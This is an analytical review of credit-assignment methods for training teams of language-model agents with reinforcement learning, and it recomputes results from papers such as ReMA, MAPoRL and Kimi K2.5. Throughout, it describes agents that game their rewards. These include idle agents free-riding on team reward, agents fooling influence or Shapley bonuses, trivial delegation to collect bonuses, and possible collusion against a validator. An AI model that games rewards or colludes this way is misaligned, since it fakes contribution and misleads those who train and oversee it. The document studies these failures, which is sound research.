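Suppose a planner solves 60% of problems alone and 70% when a helper contributes. Early in training, the helper contributes in half of the attempts and sends an empty message in the other half, so the team succeeds 65% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and the average reward as the baseline, the helper's advantage is +0.35 after a success and −0.65 after a failure, whether or not it contributed. The update therefore reinforces 60% of the helper's empty messages.

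Failures correct for this on average. Empty messages have a mean advantage of −0.05 and real contributions have one of +0.05, so with enough attempts the helper learns to contribute. But the signal is weak. In a group of eight attempts, four with empty messages and four with real contributions, those with empty messages succeed more often 25% of the time and equally often 28% of the time. It takes about 180 attempts of each kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

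If the helper's contributions don't yet affect the team reward, the helper gets no training signal, and anything that favours short outputs, such as a time penalty, can train it to contribute nothing. It then stops producing the attempts it could have learned from. Dr. MAS's separate statistics for each agent don't solve this, because an idle output still gets the same team reward as a useful one.

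### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in ReMA, an earlier system with two agents. A planning agent breaks a problem into steps and comments on progress, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. The agents take turns, share weights and differ only in their prompts. ReMA gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final answer.

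In one example, the agents must count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner notices the two Ls but misses the two Es, and calculates 7!/2! = 2,520 itself. The reasoning agent writes nothing until the planner declares the problem finished, then answers 2,520. In a team trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, Dr. MAMR, the planner instead asks which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent finds both pairs and gets the correct answer, 1,260.

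To measure idleness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message at a time, so that it could no longer use that text. They then calculated the KL divergence between its predictions for the next message with and without the block. A small divergence means that the blocked message had little influence. They compared four versions of a team built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

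| Team | MATH500 | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Both agents contribute substantially |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | The planner dominates |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against idleness | 75.6% | The gap narrows |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.4% | Both agents contribute |

The first three scores are too close to rank, since a difference of 0.6 points is three problems. The prompt not only discouraged empty messages but also told the planner to leave the final calculation to its partner. The influence measurements are better evidence of idleness than the scores. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 training steps, the team's reward also collapsed to zero.

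ReMA's training raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%, but training a single model with GRPO gave 55.1%, and Dr. MAMR gave 58.4%. Some of Dr. MAMR's lead may come from extra supervised fine-tuning, which taught its reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it gets lost.

### Does dividing by the number of turns favour idleness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's objective. To stop long conversations from dominating the update, ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt:

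$$g_t = \frac{1}{T}Z_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is turn $t$'s contribution before the division and $T$ is the number of turns. The theorem compares a short and a long attempt that start the same way and earn the same reward. The short attempt gets the larger update at turn $t$ unless the long one's $Z_t$ is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. If the short attempt has two turns and the long one has six, the long one's $Z_t$ would have to be at least three times as large.

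If the undivided contributions are equally large, the weight on each turn is:

| | 2 turns | 6 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Success (advantage +1) | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Failure (advantage −1) | −0.50 | −0.17 |

The first row supports the argument, because short successes get three times the reinforcement and exchanges with an idle agent tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues say that the theorem covers failures too. But the theorem is about the size of the gradient, so a short failure gets a larger penalty, and they are wrong to say that it "is penalized less".

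The two rows can cancel. For example, if there are four short attempts and four long ones, and two of each kind succeed, the pushes add up to zero for both kinds. If three short attempts and one long one succeed, the pushes total +1.0 for the short kind and −0.33 for the long kind. If one short attempt and three long ones succeed, the totals are −1.0 and +0.33. In this simple case, the division makes the model learn faster from short attempts, but it doesn't change which kind the model learns to favor.

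A more likely explanation is that short exchanges succeed more often at first, because models tend to get lost in long conversations. Dividing by the number of turns would then speed up the shift to short exchanges before the agents have learned to use longer ones. Zhang and colleagues found that attempts with an idle agent had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, which fits this explanation as well as theirs.

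Whatever the reason, removing the division helped. They also removed the other parts of Dr. MAMR one at a time, and the average accuracy on four benchmarks was:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| With the division by turns put back | 45.0% |
| Without the influence bonus | 43.6% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |

### Paying for influence

The influence bonus made the biggest difference. For each message, Dr. MAMR calculates how much less likely the next message becomes when the first is deleted from the conversation:

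$$I = \log p(\text{next} \mid \text{full history}) - \log p(\text{next} \mid \text{history without this message})$$

An empty message scores zero. Because one conversation is a small sample, the method averages the scores of messages that express nearly the same idea, across all attempts in the batch. It then rescales the average and adds a tenth of the result to the advantage. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reward idle messages. The code presumably uses the correct order, since the reasoning agent's influence rose during training.

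This remedy takes little compute, because the model only has to recalculate the probability of text that already exists. It is also easy to game. An instruction to repeat the number 48213 makes the partner's next message far more predictable, and so does a confident mistake that the partner accepts. An agent receives the bonus for having an effect, good or bad, and only the team's reward distinguishes the two.

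Zhang and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of training a model to score the quality of each turn. Training collapsed within 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But the paper's formula adds the quality score to the probability ratio that the algorithm clips, not to the reward. With a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.8, the sum is 1.8, far above the usual limit of about 1.2. Clipping would then stop the model from learning from successful attempts, while failures would still count. If the code matched the formula, this alone could explain the collapse.

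### Shapley values

Influence on the next message is an indirect measure of what an agent contributes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, measures the contribution to the result itself. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, asks how much the result improves when a given agent joins, and averages the answers over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\big(v(E_o \text{ with } i) - v(E_o)\big)$$

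Here $o$ runs over the $n!$ orders in which $n$ agents can join, $E_o$ is the group that joined before agent $i$, and $v$ is a group's result. With two agents, the helper's value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to the planner. If the helper in the earlier example can solve 20% of problems by itself, it gets (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the planner gets (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. These values sum to 0.7, the team's success rate.

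The table compares this with two other things the helper could do:

| | Helper contributes | Helper idles | Helper copies the planner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Helper alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Helper's shared reward | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Helper's Shapley value | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |

An idle helper now gets no credit, as intended. But the last column shows that the helper can game the method by learning to do the planner's job, which doubles its credit even though the team does worse than before. Under the shared reward, doing this would have lowered the helper's reward.

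Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to train teams of language models, and argue that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. This is not true of Shapley values in general. By a defining property that the paper itself lists, agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, so two agents that can each do the whole job split the reward. The paper reports no experiments.

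The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. To find out what a smaller team would have achieved, Yang and colleagues replay an episode up to the first message from a missing agent. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing one stays silent or a frozen model takes its place. The number of possible teams doubles with each added agent, from 8 with three agents to 512 with nine.

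### Removing one agent or replacing one message

Most of this cost disappears if the method only compares the full team with the team minus one agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this in a method called SHARP, which it describes as based on the Shapley value. A planner assigns subtasks to workers that search for information. SHARP masks one worker's part of the episode and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the difference:

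$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

In SHARP, the planner gets the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero. The method adds these credits to the shared reward and to a reward for valid tool calls.

In the two-agent example, removing one agent at a time gives the helper 0.1 if it contributes, and nothing if it idles or copies the planner. This closes the loophole in the Shapley value, but it also discourages backups and rewards a worker for being the only one who knows something. Suppose one worker finds an essential fact and gets a credit of 1. If the planner sends a second worker to double-check and it finds the same fact, removing either worker no longer changes the answer, so both workers' credits drop to zero, as does the planner's.

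SHARP's gains were small. It averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best method that used only a shared reward. Accuracy on MuSiQue, one of the four, rose from 47.0% to 47.6% with credit for the planner alone, to 48.0% with credit for the workers alone, and to 50.8% with both. After training, removing a worker would have hurt the answer in 13% of cases and improved it in 4%. It would have made no difference in the other 83%, so the extra check gave most workers a credit of zero.

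A finer method keeps the agent but replaces one of its messages. Zhang's 2026 survey describes C3, the only method it covers that estimates the credit of single messages this way. Suppose an attempt succeeded, but only 40% of attempts succeed when other plausible messages replace one of its messages. The original message then gets a credit of 0.6. This can identify a single objection that saved a long project, which would get the same credit as routine chatter under a shared reward.

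When the substitutes come from the agent's own policy, their average score serves as a baseline. On average, the credit then pushes the agent in the same direction as the shared reward, but with less noise. The method therefore adds no new incentive to game the validator, though it keeps the existing ones. If a message succeeds by fooling the validator, the method credits that message.

With four substitutes for each of 20 messages, the agents have to continue the conversation 80 times, starting halfway through on average. That produces as much text as 40 full episodes. If an episode had twice as many messages, the agents would have to write four times as much text.

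### Making contributions pay

Instead of working out who contributed, a developer can make idleness unprofitable in advance. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, start from the public goods game, in which each player pays for its own contribution while everyone shares the benefit. In their version, called MAC-SPGG, several models work one after another, and each reads either the previous output or all earlier ones. The last output is the team's answer. Agent $i$'s reward is

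$$R_i = -\ell_i + \gamma\frac{c_i^2}{B} + \frac{\rho}{n}C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(C < B)$$

where $\ell_i$ is its cost in tokens, $c_i$ its own score, $C$ the final score, $B$ the score needed for success and $P$ a penalty that everyone pays for failure. The weights $\gamma$ and $\rho$ set how much its own score and the team's score count.

Suppose there are three agents, $B = 0.8$, and both weights are 1. An agent can work, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward and gives it a score of 0.9, or idle, which subtracts 0.02 and gives it a score of 0.1. The last agent scores 0.9 either way. With only the shared part of the reward, the agent nets 0.10 by working and 0.28 by idling. Adding the bonus for the agent's own score raises these to 1.11 and 0.29.

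Liang and colleagues prove that if the weights and the penalty are large enough, the game has a single equilibrium (one in which each choice is best at every step), and in it every agent contributes and the task succeeds. Part of this result follows from their assumption that no model can score zero. The theorem also assumes perfectly rational players, whereas the experiments use PPO to train a controller for each agent that chooses how its language model generates text.

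For a team of Llama, SmolLM2 and Qwen models that could read all earlier outputs, the mechanism raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 96%. But the Qwen model alone got 92% with a few worked examples in its prompt. Working in sequence without the mechanism therefore left the team 15 points below Qwen alone, and most of the gain came from recovering that loss. Accuracy also depended on the order of the models, and was between 61% and 72% when the small SmolLM2 model went last.

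MAC-SPGG needs a score for every intermediate output, as well as weights and a threshold that suit the task. An agent can exploit the bonus by attempting the whole task, because this raises its own score more reliably than producing a partial result that would help the next agent. For open-ended tasks such as summarization, a trained evaluator provides the scores, and agents may learn to raise them without doing better work.

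### Training only the planner

Moonshot AI avoided dividing credit among agents by training only one of them. In Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on one of the company's models, this agent is an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the learning algorithm treats their output like the result of a web search. Kimi Team chose this design because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did well, and because they expected training all the agents together to be unstable.

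Frozen sub-agents can't learn to free-ride, but the orchestrator can learn not to use them. Kimi Team call this serial collapse. It is the trap from MAPoRL's game, where an agent with an unreliable partner that never changes does best to work alone. The orchestrator's reward therefore has two bonuses:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the result. The second term rewards creating sub-agents, which can lead the orchestrator to create many of them for no purpose. To discourage that, the third rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The orchestrator can still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks that always get completed, so Kimi Team gradually reduce the bonuses' weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero during training. After that, pointless delegation brings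 no bonus, but training discourages it only if it hurts the result or takes too long.

They measure time in steps, with a count similar to DeepSeek's derived latency. It adds up the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

On broad web searches, the system scored 79.0% on a combined measure of precision and completeness in finding items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison shows the benefit of the whole system but not of freezing the sub-agents, because it includes no version in which they learn too. Frozen sub-agents never adapt to the orchestrator's instructions, and the orchestrator has to work around weaknesses that training could have removed.

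### When one team reward is enough

The best argument for dividing credit finely is the length of these episodes. Zhang's survey reports that Kimi K2.5's run up to 1,500 steps with as many as 100 sub-agents, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one step. Yet Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1's teams of up to nine agents on one team reward. Zhang also notes that methods with elaborate rewards, such as *MALT* and SHARP, tend to report smaller gains than simpler ones such as Dr. MAS, perhaps because each extra reward gives agents something else to exploit. Zhang treats this as a hypothesis because the methods were never compared directly.

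The two-agent example suggests why a team reward can work. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has limited noise, however many agents share it, and all the agents learn from each attempt. The number of attempts needed depends on how much each agent affects the result. The helper that raised success by 10 points needed about 180 attempts of each kind, while one that raises it by 2 points would need about 4,800.

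Finer credit assignment could help large teams most, because they often contain agents with small effects, but it also takes the most compute for them. In the 20-message example, testing every message in one episode would take as much compute as 40 ordinary attempts. Replacing messages is a better use of that compute when a single message decides the outcome, because the comparison removes the noise from everything before that message. With only four substitutes per message, though, this method can't detect a two-point effect either.

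## What MAPoRL's experiments found

Park and colleagues tested MAPoRL on compressed versions of three small models: Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters (their paper misstates this as 3.4 billion), Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Most experiments use only Phi-3. The test sets are 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,200 from ANLI, where the agent decides whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Most tests use the full format of three agents, three turns and a majority vote, although only two agents train together.

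These results are from early 2025, and the benchmark, GSM8K, is now easy. MAPoRL's trained Phi-3 team got 80.9% of it right with nine answers per question. In *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, a later 2025 paper that trained larger models with MAPoRL, two models working on their own without further training scored higher. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 82.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 94.8%.

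### Trained and untrained discussions

The main experiment compares the trained team with three untrained copies of Phi-3. Only the second and third turns were open to training, so both teams start from the same accuracy. The figures for each turn follow from the shares of group answers that Park and colleagues report as staying right, staying wrong or changing:

| Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
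|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K, trained | 67.7% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI, trained | 48.2% | 52.2% | 53.2% |

The untrained teams would have done better if they had stopped and voted after the first turn. A tight token limit doesn't explain this, since they could write up to 600 tokens per answer, twice the trained team's limit on GSM8K.

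On GSM8K, the trained team improved mostly by keeping its right answers. In the second turn, the untrained team changed 10.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong, while the trained team changed 14.3% from wrong to right and only 2.3% from right to wrong. The trained team's net gain was therefore 11 points larger, with about 7 points from losing fewer right answers and 4 from correcting more wrong ones. But on ANLI, the trained team corrected more answers in the second turn than the untrained team (12.7% compared with 7.6%) and also lost slightly more right ones (8.6% compared with 7.2%).

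The GSM8K gain is far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were in the test. The trained team finished 12 points above the untrained team's best turn, with a standard error of about 1.7 points if the two results are treated as independent. The evidence from ANLI is weaker, since the same comparison gives a gain of 4.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. There is even less support for the claim that accuracy keeps rising as the discussion continues. In the third turn on GSM8K, the trained team corrected about 47 wrong answers and changed about 32 right answers to wrong ones, a difference that chance could produce.

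Test-set error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Park and colleagues report only one training run for each setup. A second run might have gained 8 points or 16. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a later study of debate training, averages five independent runs of every debate, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training. Its main baseline is a majority vote over the first round. MAPoRL's first-turn figures allow the same comparison, and the trained team beat that vote by 13 points on GSM8K.

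But the first-turn vote uses three answers, while the full discussion uses nine. MAPoRL's experiments don't include a vote over nine independent answers. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests, such a vote beat debate, and going from three answers to nine added 5.7 points. If Phi-3 gained as much, its vote would score about 73%, still well below the trained team's score.

### What did the agents learn?

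Park and colleagues tested whether training on 12,800 mathematics problems had simply made the agents better at mathematics. They gave the trained agents the questions without any discussion. The untrained model got 60.9% of GSM8K right, the agent trained for the second turn 60.4%, and the one trained for the third turn 61.1%. On ANLI, the figures were 45.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. From these similar scores, they conclude that the agents learned to collaborate.

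The check rules out a general improvement at solving these problems alone, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to use each other's reasoning. They could also have improved by having a second try or by following the validator's scores, and no experiment removes the second try or the scores. The lack of solo improvement may be specific to this setup. When *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* trained Llama 3.1 with MAPoRL on other mathematics problems, the model's solo accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.4% to about 87%. One possible reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues left the first turn untrained.

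The scores alone could be worth a lot. Suppose an agent on ANLI kept its answer whenever the validator accepted it, and otherwise switched to one of the other two labels at random. The agent starts out right 45.1% of the time, and the validator judges 92% of answers correctly. If it is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, this rule gives

$$0.451 \times 0.92 + 0.549 \times 0.92 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.67$$

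An agent that ignored everybody's reasoning could reach 67%, while the trained team reached 53.2%. Either the agents learned to use the scores only a little, or the scores were much less reliable on the test questions than the 92% suggests. The first explanation would support the claim about collaboration. A run with the scores hidden would help show which explanation is right.

An even simpler way to use the validator is to collect the three first answers and choose the one with the highest score. Park and colleagues don't report this comparison. Choosing by score should help most when only one of the three answers is right. A majority vote then picks a wrong answer or, if all three differ, ends in a tie that counts as one third of a correct answer. If a validator judges 91% of GSM8K answers correctly and its errors are independent, it would find the right answer in about 86% of these cases,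 even if it could only accept or reject answers and ties were broken at random.

Choosing among the first answers by score could capture most of the 13-point gain, depending on how often at least one of them was right, which the paper doesn't report. It's the baseline I would most like to see, because it needs no training of the agents and only a third as many answers.

### Transfer between the two tasks

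Agents trained on ANLI also did better in GSM8K discussions, and the other way round:

| Training and test | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Untrained, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, then GSM8K | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K, then ANLI | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% |

Park and colleagues interpret this as a general ability to collaborate that carries over to unseen tasks. Comparing against the untrained teams' third turn makes the gains look larger, because those teams had got worse by then. Compared with the untrained teams' best turn, the gains are 3.2 and 2.1 points, with standard errors of about 1.8 and 2.0. Training on a different task brought about a third of the improvement that training on GSM8K itself did, and half of the improvement that training on ANLI did.

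Some of what the team learned evidently carried over to GSM8K, since the trained team kept improving while the untrained one declined. It may have been only a habit of trusting high scores or leaving a good answer alone, which would transfer because the prompts in both tasks present the other agents' answers and scores in the same way. Two tasks with one model and one discussion format can't establish much about collaboration in general.

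### Pairs of different models

Park and colleagues also trained Phi-3 in pairs with either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, using two-turn discussions. They report that training helped these mixed pairs collaborate, and suggest that models with different strengths can achieve more together than alone. They show the results only in a chart, without exact figures.

Voting gives a pair of agents only the average of their two accuracies, because when just one agent is right, the tie counts as half a correct answer. Any improvement between turns therefore comes from agents revising their answers, and the easiest revision is for the weaker model to copy the stronger one. Compressed Llama 3 was weaker than Phi-3 in these tests despite being more than twice as large, so a pair of the two could improve a good deal this way without doing better than Phi-3 alone. The chart also can't show that mixing models helps,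 because it doesn't include a pair of two Phi-3 agents in the same format.

### Imitating good discussions

A shortcut is to train the models to reproduce good discussions. To collect these, Park and colleagues generated 12,800 GSM8K discussions with untrained agents. They dropped those with badly formatted answers or a wrong majority vote, then kept the 1,280 whose final answers the validator scored highest.

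Fine-tuning on these made the team worse. Its accuracy was 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, about 11 points below the untrained team both times. The researchers distrusted the result at first and repeated the test at several sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is), but accuracy dropped every time.

The selection probably left few examples of the behaviour they wanted. In 85% of the cases where the untrained team was right after the second turn, it had already been right after the first. Discussions that end with a very high score are likely to be about easy questions, where no agent had anything to correct. A model that imitates them gets little practice at rejecting a bad argument. This would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 11 points, so something else may have gone wrong in the fine-tuning.

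The experiment is fair evidence against this simple method. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because *Multiagent Finetuning* and *SiriuS* both improved teams by fine-tuning on examples they had selected or rewritten more carefully. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, since MAPoRL's agents trained on ten times as many questions.

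### Recomputing the bonus experiments

In a separate set of two-turn runs, Park and colleagues tried the bonuses for correcting and persuading one at a time. For the $\alpha$ bonuses, which reward an agent for correcting its own answer, they report the share of corrected answers minus the share of abandoned right answers. They do this separately for cases where most of the other agents were right, which $\alpha_1$ targets, and cases where most were wrong, which $\alpha_0$ targets. The raw shares give:

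| $\alpha_0, \alpha_1$ | Others mostly right | Others mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2286 − 0.0529 = 0.1757 | 0.1244 − 0.0563 = 0.0681 |
| 0, 2 | 0.2194 − 0.0270 = 0.1924 | 0.1259 − 0.0521 = 0.0738 |
| 2, 0 | 0.2272 − 0.0500 = 0.1772 | 0.1241 − 0.0563 = 0.0678 |

The paper credits $\alpha_1$ with a 9.5% improvement, which is correct (0.1757 to 0.1924). All of it comes from agents abandoning fewer right answers, since corrections became slightly rarer. The paper also credits $\alpha_0$ with a 2.57% gain, but this results from an arithmetic error in the baseline, which is printed as 0.0661. The raw shares give 0.0681, so the measure fell slightly, to 0.0678.

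The two difference columns also have their names the wrong way round compared with the caption. The text on the $\alpha$ bonuses follows the caption and avoids the problem. The text on the $\beta$ bonuses, which reward an agent when the others improve after its answer, follows the column headings, and so it judges each bonus by the other one's measure. Here are the shares again, now for changes in the majority opinion of the other agents:

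| $\beta_0, \beta_1$ | Agent was right ($\beta_1$) | Agent was wrong ($\beta_0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.0221 − 0.0070 = 0.0151 | 0.0226 − 0.0453 = −0.0227 |
| 0, 2 | 0.0230 − 0.0069 = 0.0161 | 0.0231 − 0.0461 = −0.0230 |
| 2, 0 | 0.0188 − 0.0011 = 0.0177 | 0.0161 − 0.0360 = −0.0199 |

The middle row has 0.0069 where the paper prints 0.0686, because the paper's decimal point is almost certainly misplaced. The paper reports a difference of 0.0161, which is consistent with 0.0069, whereas 0.0686 would give −0.0456.

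Park and colleagues judge $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ each by the measure that the other targets. They conclude that $\beta_1$ didn't help because the measure for agents that were wrong got 1.32% worse, going from −0.0227 to −0.0230. But $\beta_1$ targets the measure for agents that were right, which rose 6.6%, from 0.0151 to 0.0161. They credit $\beta_0$ with a 17.2% improvement in that same measure, from 0.0151 to 0.0177. $\beta_0$ targets the measure for agents that were wrong, where it reduced the net harm by 12%.

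The share of cases where an agent was wrong and the majority then improved fell from 0.0226 to 0.0161. $\beta_0$ improved only because the share of cases where the majority got worse fell by more. The drop in the first share is evidence against MAPoRL's interpretation of the $\beta_0$ result as a sign that agents learned to give wrong answers that others could use.

Even the corrected differences are too small to rely on. Assuming three independent answers to each GSM8K test question, the improvement from $\alpha_1$ would be about 1.5 times its standard error. The improvement from $\beta_1$ is 0.1 percentage points.

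The two baselines are also hard to reconcile. Both set every bonus to zero, but if the shares are fractions of all answers, discussion raised accuracy by 24 points in the first table, twice the gain in the main experiment, while majority opinion got slightly worse in the second. The tables may come from different tasks or count different things. The experiment gives no good reason to prefer one bonus over another until someone reruns it.

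### Partners the agents never trained with

None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning to train one agent while its partners stay fixed, so they do not test the central prediction of the two-player game. According to the paper's abstract, however, the experiments show that training single models is insufficient.

Park and colleagues did not pair trained agents with partners they had not trained with. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) did so in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, using Qwen models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They used independent PPO, the kind of algorithm MAPoRL uses, to train the models to debate GSM8K problems, and then gave them new partners.

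The smaller models' accuracy depended heavily on their partner. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model debated with the 4-billion one, both were right on 84.5% of problems, so the small model was right at least that often. With an untrained 1-billion Llama model as its partner, it was right on 37.9%. The 3-billion model fell from at least 70.6% to 55.2%. Only the largest model stayed accurate, at 90.0% with the Llama partner. The smaller models may have been adopting their partner's answers, which looks like good collaboration only when the partner is good.

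Qu and colleagues propose a remedy that trains each agent against a hostile version of its partner. An imaginary adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. If $x$ is the agent's policy, $y$ the real partner's and $U$ the expected reward, the agent maximises

$$\min_p \left[\,U(x,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y)\right]$$

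A larger $\tau$, which lets the adversary $p$ deviate further, raised the 3-billion model's accuracy with the Llama partner from 55.2% to 63.4%. In debates between the 0.6-billion and 4-billion models, the share of problems that both got right rose from 71.0% to 84.8%, though the other Qwen pairs gained 2 to 4 points. The margins of error are below one point, but they come from five evaluations of the trained models and don't cover differences between training runs.

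MAPoRL's agents might cope better with a weak partner, since the validator should give the partner's wrong answers low scores. This protection depends on the validator's accuracy, and it would fail against a partner that had learned to write high-scoring nonsense.

### No test for collusion

Park and colleagues report no test for collusion. In their statement on potential risks, they warn that the method could help malicious agents collaborate with others and cause harm. The statement doesn't cover whether ordinary agents, trained together on a validator's score, might learn to support each other's wrong answers because the validator gives those answers high scores. Accuracy against the answer key would reveal some of this, but the paper doesn't compare the agents' scores with their accuracy during training, where a growing gap would have been the first thing to look for.

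## Joint training compared with training a single model

A trained team may beat its untrained version because its agents learned to work together, because the model became better at the task, or both. Training the model alone could also have made it better at the task. MAPoRL compares its trained agents with untrained and fine-tuned agents, but not with a single model trained by reinforcement learning, so these comparisons don't show whether the agents had to learn together.

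### Copies of one trained model in every role

One can test directly whether joint training is needed by training one model alone with reinforcement learning, then putting copies of it in every role of the same workflow without further training. If this team does as well as the jointly trained one, joint training was unnecessary. Comparing a trained team with one trained model that works alone is a weaker test, because extra attempts and a second opinion can help no matter which models provide them. Zhong and colleagues include baselines in which a single model revises its own answer over several turns, with and without GRPO training, to separate the effect of extra attempts from that of teamwork.

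In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put copies of a trained model into three workflows. In the evaluator pair, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with comments. The generator gets up to three attempts in mathematics and two in coding. In the voting team, three generators answer separately, and an aggregator reads their answers and gives the final one. In the orchestration team, an orchestrator assigns work to up to three workers, and a synthesizer combines the results.

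They trained each workflow on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with weights either shared by all roles or separate for each type of role. This made 36 configurations. Every role received the same reward, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not, normalised separately for each role as in Dr. MAS.

On mathematics, the untrained 1.7-billion model got 25.9% of problems right by itself, and training it alone raised this to 49.9%. The teams built from the same model scored:

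| Team | Evaluator pair | Voting | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27% | 28% | 34% |
| Trained jointly, shared weights | 50.5% | 46.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained jointly, separate weights | 57.6% | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Copies of the model trained alone | 48.4% | 50.2% | 58.5% |

Jointly trained teams with separate weights beat untrained teams by 21 to 31 points. But teams made of copies of a model trained alone did as well as the jointly trained teams in voting and 3 points better in orchestration. Only the evaluator pair clearly benefited from joint training, beating copies of the model trained alone by 9 points.

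The other configurations mostly follow this pattern. Jointly trained voting and orchestration teams never beat the copies by more than chance could explain, and in orchestration on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model, the copies scored 8 points higher. The evaluator pair with separate weights beat the copies in five of six settings, all but coding with the 4-billion-parameter model, where the pair scored 30.3% and the copies 39.3%. With shared weights, the pair clearly led only in coding with the smallest model, by 1.9 points.

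Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration once and chose its best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report scores, so small differences between configurations are weak evidence that one is better. With 1,412 mathematics problems, the standard error of a single score is already about 1.3 points.

### Why voting teams gained so little

An even simpler method beat the trained voting teams. Zeng and colleagues sampled three answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone and took the most common one. This reached 57.8% accuracy, 7 percentage points more than the voting team trained with separate weights, and used about the same number of tokens.

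The aggregator had mostly learned to side with the majority, and a simple majority vote gives almost the same result without an aggregator model. When two voters were right and one was wrong, or the reverse, it sided with the majority in 89% of cases, up from 73% before training. When only one voter was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, it chose the correct answer in 5 of 21 cases.

The voters were also worse at solving problems than a model trained alone, partly because of the shared reward. Averaged over the mathematics checkpoints, about a quarter of the rewarded voter answers were wrong, and they earned the reward because the team had found the right answer without them. Rewarding each voter for its own answer raised the team's best score from 50.9% to 56.0%, although no voter had been idle in the usual sense under the shared reward.

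### What the evaluator and generator learn together

Each attempt at a mathematics problem is limited to 5,120 tokens. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter generator finished 97% of its first attempts within the limit, but only 28% of the finished attempts were correct. At the trained pair's best checkpoint, it finished 42% of its first attempts, and 89% of those were correct. The generator had learned to keep working on a difficult problem until it reached the limit, which would hurt a model that had only one attempt.

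The evaluator learned mainly to check whether an attempt contained an answer, and it missed most wrong answers. It sent back 99% of the unfinished first attempts without a correct answer, but only 15% of the finished wrong ones. The generator later solved 293 of the 808 problems it had left unfinished, but none of the 67 where it had finished with a wrong answer.

A fixed rule can do that job. Zeng and colleagues removed the evaluator and let the generator continue whenever the limit cut it off. They also applied this rule to the model trained alone, or gave that model more room for a single answer:

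| Mathematics accuracy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone, one answer | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Trained alone, retry if cut off | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
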